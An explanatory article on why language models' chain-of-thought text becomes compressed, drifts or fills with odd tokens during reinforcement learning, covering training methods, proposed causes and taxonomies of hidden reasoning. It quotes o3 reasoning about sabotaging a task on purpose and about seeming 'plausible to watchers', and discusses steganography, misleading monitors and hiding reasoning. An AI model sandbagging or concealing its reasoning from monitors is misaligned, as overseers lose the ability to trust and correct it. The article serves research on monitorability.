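# How Chain-of-Thought Text Changes in Training: Compression, Drift and Filler Tokens

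## How models are trained to reason in text

A chain of thought is the text that a large language model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. Developers now train many models to write such text at length, and its language sometimes changes during training. The model may drop articles and verbs, give familiar words private meanings, switch between English and Chinese within a line, or repeat one word many times for no apparent reason. Researchers disagree about why this happens, and much of the disagreement is about how the training works, particularly which parts of the text developers reward.

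### Text as working memory

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. That token is added to the input for the next step. If a model multiplying 17 by 24 first writes "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68", it has both partial products in its input when it adds them.

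Writing down partial results matters because of how the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, works. It passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only upward through the stack, so a result that forms near the top can re-enter at the bottom only as a written token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought, which therefore serves as working memory. This does not guarantee that a human can read the chain of thought, since the architecture would allow tokens to carry meanings entirely different from their usual ones. Korbak and colleagues attribute the mostly readable reasoning of current models to a strong tendency toward natural language, which models acquire from their first stage of training.

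### The stages of training

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of mostly human text. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) starts from the observation that such text seldom spells out the thinking behind it.

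Some developers use midtraining before the main reinforcement learning stage. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, one model inserts thoughts into ordinary pretraining text, and a second model learns to imitate the result. Reinforcement learning then improves the second model's thoughts, with a language model as judge. Midtraining also appears to make later training more effective. In controlled experiments in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), midtraining followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard problems outside the training distribution, with the same amount of compute.

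Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example texts, is the more common way to teach the form of a chain of thought. The examples are often written by other models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 Think, an open reasoning model (*Olmo 3*, 2025), learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. A quirk of phrasing that arose under one model's rewards could therefore spread to another model through imitation alone.

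The next stage is outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes the successful attempts more likely, whatever the chain of thought looks like. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the clearest published case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company DeepSeek trained from the base model without fine-tuning it first. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to the required format, which mainly meant placing the reasoning between designated tags. During training, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and the responses grew steadily longer. The chains of thought were hard to read, and some mixed English with Chinese.

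DeepSeek built R1 itself largely to repair those faults, and did so by imitating and scoring the chain of thought at several points.

| Stage of DeepSeek-R1 | What the model learns from | Treatment of the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 14.8 trillion tokens of text | No separate chain of thought yet |
| "Cold-start" fine-tuning | Thousands of reasoning examples | The model imitates it |
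| First reinforcement learning | Rewards for correctness, format and language | The reward covers its tags and its language |
| Second fine-tuning, restarting from the base model | About 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others | The model imitates it |
| Second reinforcement learning | The same rewards, plus helpfulness and harmlessness | The reward covers its tags, language and harmlessness |

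The language reward is the proportion of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. DeepSeek found that it slightly reduced performance but kept it because it made the reasoning more readable. The last stage adds the safety and style training that most commercial models receive. In this stage, the helpfulness reward applies only to the final summary, while the harmlessness reward applies to the whole response, including the reasoning. R1 is therefore a poor example of purely outcome-based training, while R1-Zero is a fairly good one.

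Accounts differ on how necessary the cold start was. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), one reason for it is stability, since reinforcement learning straight from the base model produces degenerate output such as language mixing and repetitive loops. R1-Zero's scores, however, suggest that its reasoning worked well enough and that readability suffered more. Marjanović and colleagues caution that R1's strikingly human reasoning may owe much to curation, because the cold-start data included R1-Zero's own output after filtering and correction by human annotators.

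Developers can also score the chain of thought by mistake. OpenAI disclosed that some reinforcement learning runs had graded the chains of thought of released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss in how well a monitor could use the text, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function in training that affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Even without such errors, training the answer to please may alter the style of the reasoning, because the same weights produce both, as Korbak and colleagues point out. People outside a company therefore can't easily verify a claim that its model's odd language arose with no pressure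 on the chain of thought.

### What the reward reinforces

DeepSeek introduced the algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model produces a group of $G$ attempts, and attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes an advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than its fellows:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

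Here "std" is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of 16 attempts, the number DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, a correct answer might earn 1 and a wrong one 0. If four attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about +3.87. If all succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that question.

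Under outcome supervision, GRPO gives this one number to every token of the attempt. The step that solved the problem gets +3.87, and so does a stray word that the model repeated just before it. Training can separate the two only over many attempts, because a useless token should appear in failures about as often as in successes, so the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, in which a second model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. This assigns credit more precisely, but it makes the reward depend directly on the chain of thought.

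Developers often want shorter reasoning, or reasoning that stays close to where it started, and they subtract something from the reward to get it. In general form:

$$R = r - \lambda L - \beta D$$

The term $r$ is the reward for the outcome. $L$ is the number of tokens the model wrote, and $\lambda$ is the price of each, so $\lambda L$ is the length penalty. $D$ measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets how much that movement costs. This last term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In its simplest form each token adds the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities. A token that the trained model writes with probability 50% and the reference model would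 have written with probability 1% adds log 50, or about 3.9, to $D$. (GRPO normally subtracts the KL term from the training objective instead of from each attempt's reward, with much the same purpose.)

Even a light length penalty can push a model steadily toward brevity on questions it has already mastered, because of how the advantage is calculated. Suppose all 16 attempts are correct. Without a penalty, their rewards are identical and the group provides no training signal. With a penalty, only length distinguishes the attempts, and dividing by the standard deviation scales that difference up to full size, however small $\lambda$ is. Some researchers drop the division for a related reason. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that it gives extra weight to questions on which the attempts hardly vary. Experiments are needed to show whether the pressure for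 brevity yields denser sentences or simply fewer of them.

The KL penalty keeps the text close to human language less strictly than its definition suggests. *DeepSeekMath* used a $\beta$ of 0.04, R1-Zero used 0.001, and Olmo 3 Think had no KL penalty. Every 400 steps of R1-Zero's 10,400-step run, DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained. Updating the reference this way limits sudden changes but still allows the text to drift slowly from the starting language.

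### Three changes in the text

Compression means expressing the same content in fewer tokens. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage in which o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, considers doing a task badly on purpose: "we can sabotage in more direct way: Provide poor model predictions maybe constant predictions". The passage omits an article and a conjunction without losing any meaning.

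Semantic drift is a gradual change in what a model uses a word to mean, whether or not the change is useful. A few lines later, o3 writes about wanting to "appear plausible to watchers", where the watchers seem to be people who might inspect its work. This is a mild case, and one commenter on the post thought the word's ordinary meaning was enough to explain its use. A single transcript can only suggest drift. To establish it, a researcher would need to compare how the model uses the word at earlier and later points in training.

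Filler tokens are tokens whose meaning is irrelevant to the problem, whether or not their presence helps the model. Another transcript in the post contains "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". These words seem irrelevant to any task, but the label is provisional for real words because it is hard to rule out that they have a private meaning for the model. The label better fits a case a commenter described, in which GPT-5 transcripts from the evaluation group METR contained long runs of dots, nearly always in blocks of sixteen.

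All three terms describe text without specifying what caused it. A missing article such as "the" might result from a penalty on tokens or from imitating how people write notes, and the sentence would look the same either way. 1a3orn lists six possible causes, several of which could produce more than one of these changes. Language mixing doesn't fit under just one of the terms, because a Chinese word in an English sentence may be shorter than its English equivalent, may have taken on a special use, or may have been about as probable as the English word.

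### Legible text and faithful text

A chain of thought is legible if a human or another model can follow it, and faithful if it accurately reports the reasoning that produced the answer. It can have either property without the other. A model may write a clear derivation of an answer it had already reached before it started writing, or it may write shorthand that readers can't follow but that contains exactly the steps it used.

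*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to grade chains of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and, separately, on coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the answer. A complete proof in the wrong language scores 0 for legibility but can still score 4 for coverage. A chain of thought made only of filler dots scores 0 for coverage. On hard benchmarks, all five models graded, including DeepSeek-R1, averaged above 97% of the maximum legibility score. Strange text was evidently rare in that setting, although the sample included only correct answers and did not include o3.

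Measures of legibility differ in how they treat compression. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts brevity towards legibility, and also tests whether a weaker model can finish a problem from a partial trace. Clipped prose would score better for brevity but might be harder for the weaker model to continue.

Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the text. Researchers instead test for effects that faithful reasoning should have. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) examines whether the information behind the answer passes through the chain of thought or bypasses it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports experiments in which outcome-based training raised accuracy without making the written reasoning more important to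 the answer.

Reading the steps in a chain of thought also reveals surprisingly little about which ones matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut chains of thought into steps, let the model continue 50 times from each point, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model made two self-checking remarks that read almost the same. The first did not change how often the model reached that answer, but the second, which exposed a sign error, raised the rate from about 52% to about 94%. Capable language models were better than a simple baseline at picking out such steps, but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the data. Most of the data came from small models on mathematics problems, so the shortfall may be a different size in the largest systems. Causal tests of this kind can show that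 the answer depends on a stretch of text, but not that the text reports any reasoning, since a run of dots could also pass.

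## The proposed causes of strange reasoning text and how they are classified

1a3orn drew up the list of six causes in October 2025 because discussion of the subject seemed to settle too early on one or two of them. The six can operate together:

- New better language: the model adopts nonstandard words or grammar because they help it reason more compactly or effectively.
- Spandrels: training reinforces a purposeless habit that happened to accompany good reasoning. (In evolutionary biology, a spandrel is a by-product of some other trait.)
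- Context refresh: the model writes unrelated text, so that earlier, unproductive reasoning has less influence on what comes next.
- Deliberate obfuscation: the model writes obscurely in order to hide its reasoning from people.
- Natural drift: nothing holds the text to human language, so it wanders off without becoming any better for the task.
- Conflicting shards: two habits that work well separately interfere with each other when a question triggers both.

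The list came from reading many chains of thought and not from experiments, and 1a3orn presents it as speculation.

### Usefulness and thought

1a3orn also charts the causes on two axes: whether the strange text is useful to the model, and whether it is thought, meaning that the text itself does some of the reasoning. A new better language is both useful and thought. Context refresh is useful but not thought, much as a walk can help someone who is stuck on a problem. A spandrel is neither. Natural drift is thought but not useful, because the text still carries the reasoning but its strangeness doesn't help the model.

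The remaining two causes are harder to classify. Obfuscation might help a model that had something to hide, but it would not help solve the problem, so its classification depends on what the text is supposed to be useful for. Conflicting shards produce useless text, and it is unclear whether the garbled output of two reasoning habits counts as thought.

According to 1a3orn, most existing explanations treat the strange text as useful thought. Safety researchers have good reason to focus on that possibility, since it would mean that models do useful reasoning in a language people can't follow. 1a3orn is most confident that the other explanations in the chart deserve more attention, because useful thought almost certainly doesn't account for all of the strange text.

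1a3orn considers the chart "probably an overly neat decomposition". Applying the word "thought" to a language model is partly an analogy, and context refresh looks more like managing one's thinking than like not thinking. The list may also miss other moves of that kind. One commenter described chanting "math math math" to get into a mathematical frame of mind, and suggested that models might use certain words the same way, to steer their reasoning without stating any of it. Another commenter wondered whether repeated tokens might support some computation inside the network unrelated to their meaning, and counted this as useful thought that isn't a language. That case is hard to place on the chart because "thought" can refer either to what the words say or to what the network computes while writing them.

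The cause of a strange token may also change during training. In 1a3orn's example, the token starts as a spandrel, perhaps a word that the model repeated by chance in a few successful attempts. Later the repetition happens to help the model get unstuck, so training favours it for that effect. Eventually the token becomes part of an efficient way of reasoning. 1a3orn therefore expects the true account to resemble a phase diagram, with different causes dominating at different points in training. No model has been shown to go through this sequence. If one did, a test on the finished model might show what the token does now but not why the model first wrote it.

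### Three other classifications

Arun Jose looked for illegible reasoning in 14 models in 2025 and considers three hypotheses to explain it. The strange text might be a meaningless artifact of unstable training. It might be vestigial reasoning, which no longer expresses the argument but still helps the model, perhaps because each extra token gives the network another round of computation. Or it might be what Jose calls complex steganography, in which the model encodes information densely in the text or reasons with concepts that don't translate easily into ordinary language. Jose favours vestigial reasoning, partly because one model gave worse answers without the illegible part of its text.

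*Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy posted on LessWrong, divides hidden reasoning into four classes. The first, neuralese, is long reasoning that never becomes text. Some safety researchers had instead used that word for an alien language written in tokens, and the resulting confusion prompted the taxonomy. The second class, hidden parallelised reasoning, covers important steps that the network computes while writing but leaves out of the text. The third, encoded reasoning, puts information into the text in a form that a monitor (a person or model checking the text) can't decode. It includes steganography, where the text looks ordinary but has an additional meaning, and linguistic drift, where the language itself is unfamiliar. In the fourth, dazzling, the text persuades the monitor that bad behaviour is harmless. The post acknowledges that this classification isn't highly principled and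 may be revised.

The third scheme classifies chains of thought by how they relate to the answer. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) describe three "pathologies" that make the text unreliable for monitoring. In post-hoc rationalisation, the model reaches its answer before the chain of thought or early in it, then writes a justification. In encoded reasoning, the answer depends on the text, but the text uses conventions that go beyond the words' normal meaning. In internalised reasoning, the model uses the computation that writing tokens makes possible, but the tokens don't express the reasoning. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models to show each pathology so that they could test metrics for telling them apart. Those models illustrate the pathologies but don't show how often ordinary training produces them.

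The table matches the six causes with their nearest counterparts. The matches follow from the definitions, and some are loose.

| | Jose's hypotheses | *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts mainly by | Function, with a suggested cause | Effect on a reader | Function: how the answer depends on the text |
| New better language | Complex steganography | Linguistic drift | Encoded reasoning if words have private meanings; no pathology if the text is only clipped |
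| Spandrels | Meaningless artifact, or vestigial reasoning if the text still helps | No category | No category |
| Context refresh | Closest to vestigial reasoning | No category | No category |
| Deliberate obfuscation | No category | Steganography, linguistic drift or dazzling | Encoded reasoning if the answer depends on the hidden content |
| Natural drift | No category | Linguistic drift | Encoded reasoning if words have private meanings |
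| Conflicting shards | Closest to meaningless artifact | No category | No category |

1a3orn's list sorts strange reasoning text by cause, although the chart then rearranges the list by function. "New better language" and "natural drift" are separate causes in the list, but both count as linguistic drift in a scheme based on what a reader sees. Linguistic drift also includes compressed sentences, language mixing and jargon, so it is much broader than semantic drift.

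Under Liu and colleagues' definitions, some "new better language" counts as a pathology and some does not. A paraphrase of o3's clipped remark about sabotage would serve the later reasoning just as well, so the clipping isn't a pathology. But if o3 had come to use "watchers" in a private sense, a paraphraser might replace it with a word that lacked that sense, and the reasoning could suffer. Liu and colleagues would call this private usage encoded reasoning. A finding of encoded reasoning does not establish that the model meant to hide anything or that its code is more efficient than English.

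Jose's scheme divides spandrels into two kinds. In a comment on 1a3orn's post, Jose supported "a version of the spandrel hypothesis" but expected somewhat worse performance if the strange tokens were all removed. A spandrel in 1a3orn's sense has no function, so removing it should have little or no effect on performance. Jose acknowledged that the two are hard to tell apart, since a model may do worse simply because the text is unfamiliar without its usual tokens.

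Sources use the word "steganography" differently. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* uses it only for text that looks monitorable, while Jose applies it to densely packed or alien reasoning that may look very strange. A passage such as "vantage illusions parted illusions" could therefore count as steganography for Jose but not under the taxonomy. 1a3orn's six causes do not include post-hoc rationalisation or much internalised reasoning, because the text in these cases may read well. For example, Liu and colleagues' models with internalised reasoning learned to write fluent reasoning about a different problem from the one they were solving. Strange text and uninformative text overlap only partly, so a developer who fixes one problem may leave the other.

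### Deliberate obfuscation

According to this hypothesis, models have learned that people read their chains of thought and are already in an adversarial relationship with those people, so the models write in a way that conceals their thinking. 1a3orn includes it for completeness but does not find it "particularly credible".

The main objection is that outcome-based training provides no obvious way for a habit of concealing reasoning to develop. When the reward depends only on the answer, an obscure attempt earns no more than an equally correct plain one. Concealment could spread only by accident or because it helped solve the problem, and if it helped, hiding the reasoning would not be why it spread.

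The objection no longer holds once developers score the chain of thought. Liu and colleagues cite OpenAI research in which penalising "bad thoughts" led models to write innocent-looking reasoning while still misbehaving. 1a3orn believed that most developers were avoiding this mistake. A commenter on the post pointed out that only OpenAI had publicly claimed to avoid it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed accidental scoring. Some training runs could therefore realistically create pressure to conceal. Such pressure is still an odd explanation for strange text, because the models in OpenAI's research came to look harmless, whereas repeated nonsense words attract scrutiny.

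The transcripts also fit the hypothesis badly. o3 discussed sabotage in readable English, and its strangest passages often contain nothing obviously worth hiding. Shortly before one long run of repeated words, it wrote of its evaluators that "they can't see internal reasoning". If it believed this, it had no reason to disguise its reasoning from them. 1a3orn adds that models hiding from overseers should use odd words more in alignment tests, where someone is likely to be checking, but o3 used at least some of these words slightly more on ordinary science puzzles. If the hypothesis were right, models trained only on mathematics should also write less strangely, because they have no reason to think about observers. 1a3orn thinks this is probably false too, although the post offers no measurements.

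To obfuscate deliberately, a model must also be able to control its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a 2026 study that tested this ability with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to write it entirely in lowercase. A model's controllability score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction. The study tested 13 reasoning models, and the frontier models among them scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so the low scores were not simply due to misunderstanding.

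Larger models did somewhat better, and telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. But control declined as models reasoned for longer or received more reinforcement learning. The score of one open 7-billion-parameter model fell more than tenfold while it trained on mathematics. This decline is a problem for the obfuscation hypothesis, because strange text tends to appear after long reinforcement learning, just when deliberate control seems to be getting weaker. However, the tenfold drop comes from only one small model, and other kinds of training may have a different effect.

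OpenAI acknowledges that following an instruction about style is only a proxy for whether a model with aims of its own could hide them from a monitor. The study covers a narrow range of instructions and could overestimate or underestimate that ability. The single score may also combine different skills, since Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found that adding or restyling text and leaving things out behave as separate abilities.

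By September 2026 the newest models no longer scored so low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on the question-answering part of the same test, comparing chains of thought of similar length because longer ones are harder to control. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI had called the original finding reassuring, but said it did not know why control was poor or whether it would stay poor. Its *Safety overview* (2026) treats the increase as part of a decline in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning, although OpenAI had seen no evidence that Astra was concealing reasoning inside ordinary text.

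It is therefore reasonable to argue that earlier models were unable to obfuscate deliberately, but this argument is much weaker for Astra. The argument from training incentives still applies to any model whose chain of thought really went unscored. Astra's score also shows only that it can follow such instructions when given them, not that it would choose to write obscurely on its own.

### Conflicting shards

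A shard here is a procedure that a model has learned because it works well in certain situations. 1a3orn suggests that two shards may conflict when an unusual question activates both. 1a3orn compares this to the Stroop effect, in which people struggle to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue because their habit of reading interferes. Another example is a distracted person who mixes up two sensible actions and puts the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge.

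A language model can act only by writing tokens, so any conflict between its habits has to appear in the text. People whose habits conflict seldom babble, partly because it would be embarrassing and partly because they can keep their confusion to themselves.

Some of o3's transcripts fit this account fairly well. In one, o3 weighs an instruction from the user against one from the developer. In another, it considers whether to admit that it underperformed on purpose, then begins repeating "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim". Training may well have given the model separate habits of pursuing a goal and of being candid, which would conflict here. But 1a3orn uses the second transcript to illustrate context refresh, because o3 resumes its reasoning after the repetition. The two explanations are compatible, since a conflict could start the repetition, which could then help end the conflict.

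Under this hypothesis, strange text should be more common on unusual questions, such as those that combine two difficult topics that rarely occur together. On familiar questions, training should already have resolved the conflicts, just as practice helps people overcome the Stroop effect. For the same reason, conflicting shards alone should not cause a large rise in strange text during training.

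No published experiment appears to have tested either prediction directly. Jose found more illegible reasoning on harder questions, but a question can be hard without being unusual. The comparison between o3's science puzzles and its alignment tests was not designed to test these predictions. If the alignment tests were less familiar than the science puzzles, o3's slightly greater use of some odd words on the puzzles is weak evidence against the hypothesis.

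A commenter on 1a3orn's post quoted a report on CWM, a code model from Meta, that gives a little evidence on the second prediction. According to the report, gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning. It can increase later, when training reinforces successful attempts that happen to contain it, especially on long software engineering tasks. The early decline fits a model learning to resolve conflicts, but the lower reward explains it just as well. The later increase needs another cause, and the report's explanation is close to the spandrel hypothesis. Conflicting shards could still have produced the first gibberish, which training then preserved.

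Researchers could test directly whether conflicting shards cause strange text by writing questions that combine two topics a model handles legibly on their own. Graders would compare the legibility of the model's reasoning on these questions and on single-topic questions of equal difficulty. They would compare chains of thought of similar length, since Jose found that chains of thought become less legible as they go on. The researchers could then train the model on the combined questions. If conflicting shards were responsible, the strange text should fade with training.

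## The view that reasoning text becomes more efficient

Every token in a chain of thought takes computing time, so long reasoning costs money and keeps users waiting. Ahuja, Vaddamanu and Patra make this point in *EfficientXLang* (2025), adding that models often write far more than a problem needs and that several research groups have responded with rewards that favour short reasoning. The efficiency view holds that such rewards should make the text denser, whether or not people can still read it. If a correct answer earns more when the model uses fewer tokens, and nobody scores the wording, then expressing the same reasoning in fewer tokens raises the reward, and training should find ways to do so.

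1a3orn calls this cause a "new better language" and describes two ways it could develop. A model might use a few ordinary words in slightly special senses, then more of them, until the senses and the links between them form a new language. Or it might switch between two languages, as bilingual people do, at shorter and shorter intervals until they merge into a creole.

A commenter on the post, MattN, made a version of the argument that needs no length penalty. A model does a lot of computation for each token, but most of the detail is lost when it picks one. A model rewarded only for success should therefore learn to convey as much useful information as it can with each choice. In "a firm plan", for example, the model could have written "robust", "sound" or any of five other adjectives instead of "firm", and a choice among eight words can carry $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000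 tokens, each token could carry at most about 16.6 bits.

1a3orn replied that the eight adjectives already differ in meaning, since a plan can be reasonable without being robust. It is unclear why a model would build a second code on top of distinctions it already knows how to use. 1a3orn also mentioned research suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens patterns a model already has, and that models struggle to reason in hidden codes even when researchers try to teach them. Neither side offered measurements. The reply is a good answer to the idea of a secret code in synonyms but a weaker one to the idea of ordinary shortening, because pretraining text is full of notes, tables and formulas that a model could draw on.

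### The laws behind the argument

Human languages also seem to have become efficient without anyone designing them, which gives the efficiency view much of its plausibility. Linguists have described several regularities in languages that might reflect such a process.

The best known concerns how often people use each word. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf observed that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, and the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot added a shift that fits the data better:

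$$f(r) = \frac{C}{(r+q)^s}$$

Here $r$ is the word's rank, with 1 for the most common word, $f(r)$ is its frequency, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the size of the text. *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language* (Piantadosi, 2014) gives typical values of about 1 for $s$ and 2.7 for $q$. With those values, the most common word occurs about 3.4 times as often as the tenth, compared with ten times as often without the shift $q$.

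Zipf and Mandelbrot both linked this pattern to efficient communication, but Piantadosi lists more than a dozen ways to derive it, including random typing and a tendency to reuse words that have already come up. The fact that a theory predicts the law is therefore very weak evidence for it. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg used three statistical tests in *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution* (2010) to show that randomly typed text doesn't match real text closely. But other explanations don't require pressure for efficiency either. In a computer model that Lestrade describes in *Unzipping Zipf's law* (2017), the pattern arises because word classes differ greatly in size and because words must be specific enough to distinguish things but general enough to reuse.

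A length penalty does not reproduce any of these pressures directly, because it depends on the number of tokens, not on how often each one occurs. A language model also learns word frequencies that roughly follow Zipf's law from human text, before reinforcement learning begins. 1a3orn expects the words a model uses for thinking to follow the law, so the law could be a test for meaningful text, but it is weak evidence that training favours brevity.

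Zipf's law of abbreviation, that common words tend to be short, is more relevant. *Direct and indirect evidence of compression of word lengths* (Petrini, Casas-i-Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) found that the law also holds for the duration of spoken words in 46 languages from 14 families. Zipf explained the law by the principle of least effort: people save effort when the words they say most often are short.

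Information theory makes the same point more exactly. *Compression and the origins of Zipf's law of abbreviation* (2015) shows that minimising the average length of a code can produce the law. In an ideal code, the length of a word $w$ depends on its probability $p(w)$:

$$|w| \propto -\log p(w)$$

Suppose four messages have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If they get the binary codes 0, 10, 110 and 111, the average length is 1.75 digits, compared with 2 if every code had two digits. Giving the longest codes to the two most common messages would raise the average to 2.625.

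Speakers tend to save effort, but listeners need to be able to tell words apart. In a 2017 experiment by Kanwal and colleagues, people communicating in an artificial language preferred longer messages when these took no extra effort, because the listener could distinguish them more easily. Short words therefore seem to depend on longer ones taking more effort to produce. Purely outcome-based training doesn't penalize length, since a correct answer gets the same reward after 1,000 tokens as after 10,000, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer. A length penalty reduces the reward for longer responses, so training with one creates something like the pressure for least effort.

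However, the length of a model's reasoning is counted in tokens rather than letters or seconds. Developers usually build a vocabulary of tokens by repeatedly merging the character sequences that most often occur together, so most common English words already take a single token. "Because" and "as" each take one, for example. Much of the abbreviation that Zipf described has therefore happened before training starts, and a model can save few tokens by shortening common words. To use fewer tokens, it has to leave words out or use one token to express what would otherwise take several.

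The last regularity is uniform information density, the idea that speakers spread information evenly over an utterance. The information in a word $w$ is its surprisal, $-\log_2 p(w \mid c)$, where $c$ is the preceding context. The information rate is the surprisal divided by the word's length. Every channel has a capacity, the highest rate at which the listener can still decode the message reliably. A speaker causes errors above this rate and wastes time below it.

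Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *Word lengths are optimized for efficient communication*, concluded from this idea that a word's length should depend on its average surprisal, and found that this predicted length much better than frequency did in 10 languages. Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Optimality of Word Lengths*, found a flaw in the derivation. If the aim is to keep the rate close to a capacity $C$, with squared deviations as the cost, the best length is

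$$|w| = \frac{1}{C} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}[H^2]}{\mathbb{E}[H]}$$

where $H$ is the word's surprisal and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the contexts in which the word occurs. In their example, a word has a surprisal of 2 bits in ten contexts and 24 bits in an eleventh, and the capacity is 2 bits per letter. The average surprisal is 4 bits, so the 2011 formula gives a length of 2 letters. The corrected formula gives 7, because a two-letter word would overload the listener in the one surprising context.

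Pimentel and colleagues tested the formulas on 13 languages and found that word frequency alone predicted word length better than either formula. *The optimality of word lengths* (Petrini, Casas-i-Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) also reports that later work found the 2011 pattern to be weaker than Zipf's law of abbreviation and absent from some languages. The linguistic evidence is therefore stronger for a pressure to be brief than for a pressure to spread information evenly.

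A model trained with a length penalty may still face a version of the second pressure. The penalty applies equally to every token, but an article that the model would write with 90% probability carries only 0.15 bits, while a noun with a probability of one in a thousand carries about 10. Dropping the article therefore saves a token and loses almost no information. However, the network has a fixed number of layers to process each token, so there may be a density beyond which it can no longer use its own text reliably. Training would discourage text that dense because the model would get fewer answers right, even though the length penalty would not.

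### Codes invented by artificial agents

Experiments with small neural networks can isolate the effect of penalizing length, because the networks have no human language to imitate. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) trained a "speaker" network and a "listener" network together. The speaker received one of 1,000 inputs, some far more often than others, and sent the listener a string of symbols. The listener had to identify the input from that string.

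With 40 symbols available and a limit of 30 per message, the average message was 29.4 symbols long. The most common inputs had the longest messages, which is the opposite of an efficient code. An optimal code would have averaged 2.29 symbols, and common English words average 3.68 letters when weighted by frequency. Tests on untrained networks suggested that messages were long because the listener could distinguish long ones more easily, while the speaker had no penalty for writing them. The messages also contained far more long runs of the same symbol than the symbol frequencies would predict.

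Chaabouni and colleagues then penalized the speaker 0.5 per symbol. The average message length fell to 7.22, and common inputs now had the shortest messages. In a different setting, with 1,000 symbols, a penalty of 1 brought the code close to the optimum, while larger penalties kept the networks from learning to communicate.

Penalizing length did not shorten messages in every setting. In *LazImpa*, Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020) used a similar game and replaced symbols at random to see which ones affected the listener's guess. Without a length penalty, only 11% did, and nearly all of these were at the end of the message. Rita and colleagues then added a penalty that grew as the networks became more accurate, but the messages stayed close to the maximum length. Shortening them removed the useful symbols at the end, which lowered accuracy and therefore the penalty. Under their formula,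 a drop in accuracy from 99% to 90% makes the penalty about 73 times smaller.

The messages became short only when Rita and colleagues also trained the listener to guess the input after every symbol, which moved the useful symbols to the front. The average weighted length was then 3.78, close to the 3.55 of natural languages, and 60% of the symbols affected the guess. The earlier experiment probably succeeded with an ordinary listener because its length penalty was higher and did not switch off automatically. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review of this research, concludes that once researchers build in a bias for efficiency, agents develop codes that, like human languages, use shorter forms for more frequent meanings.

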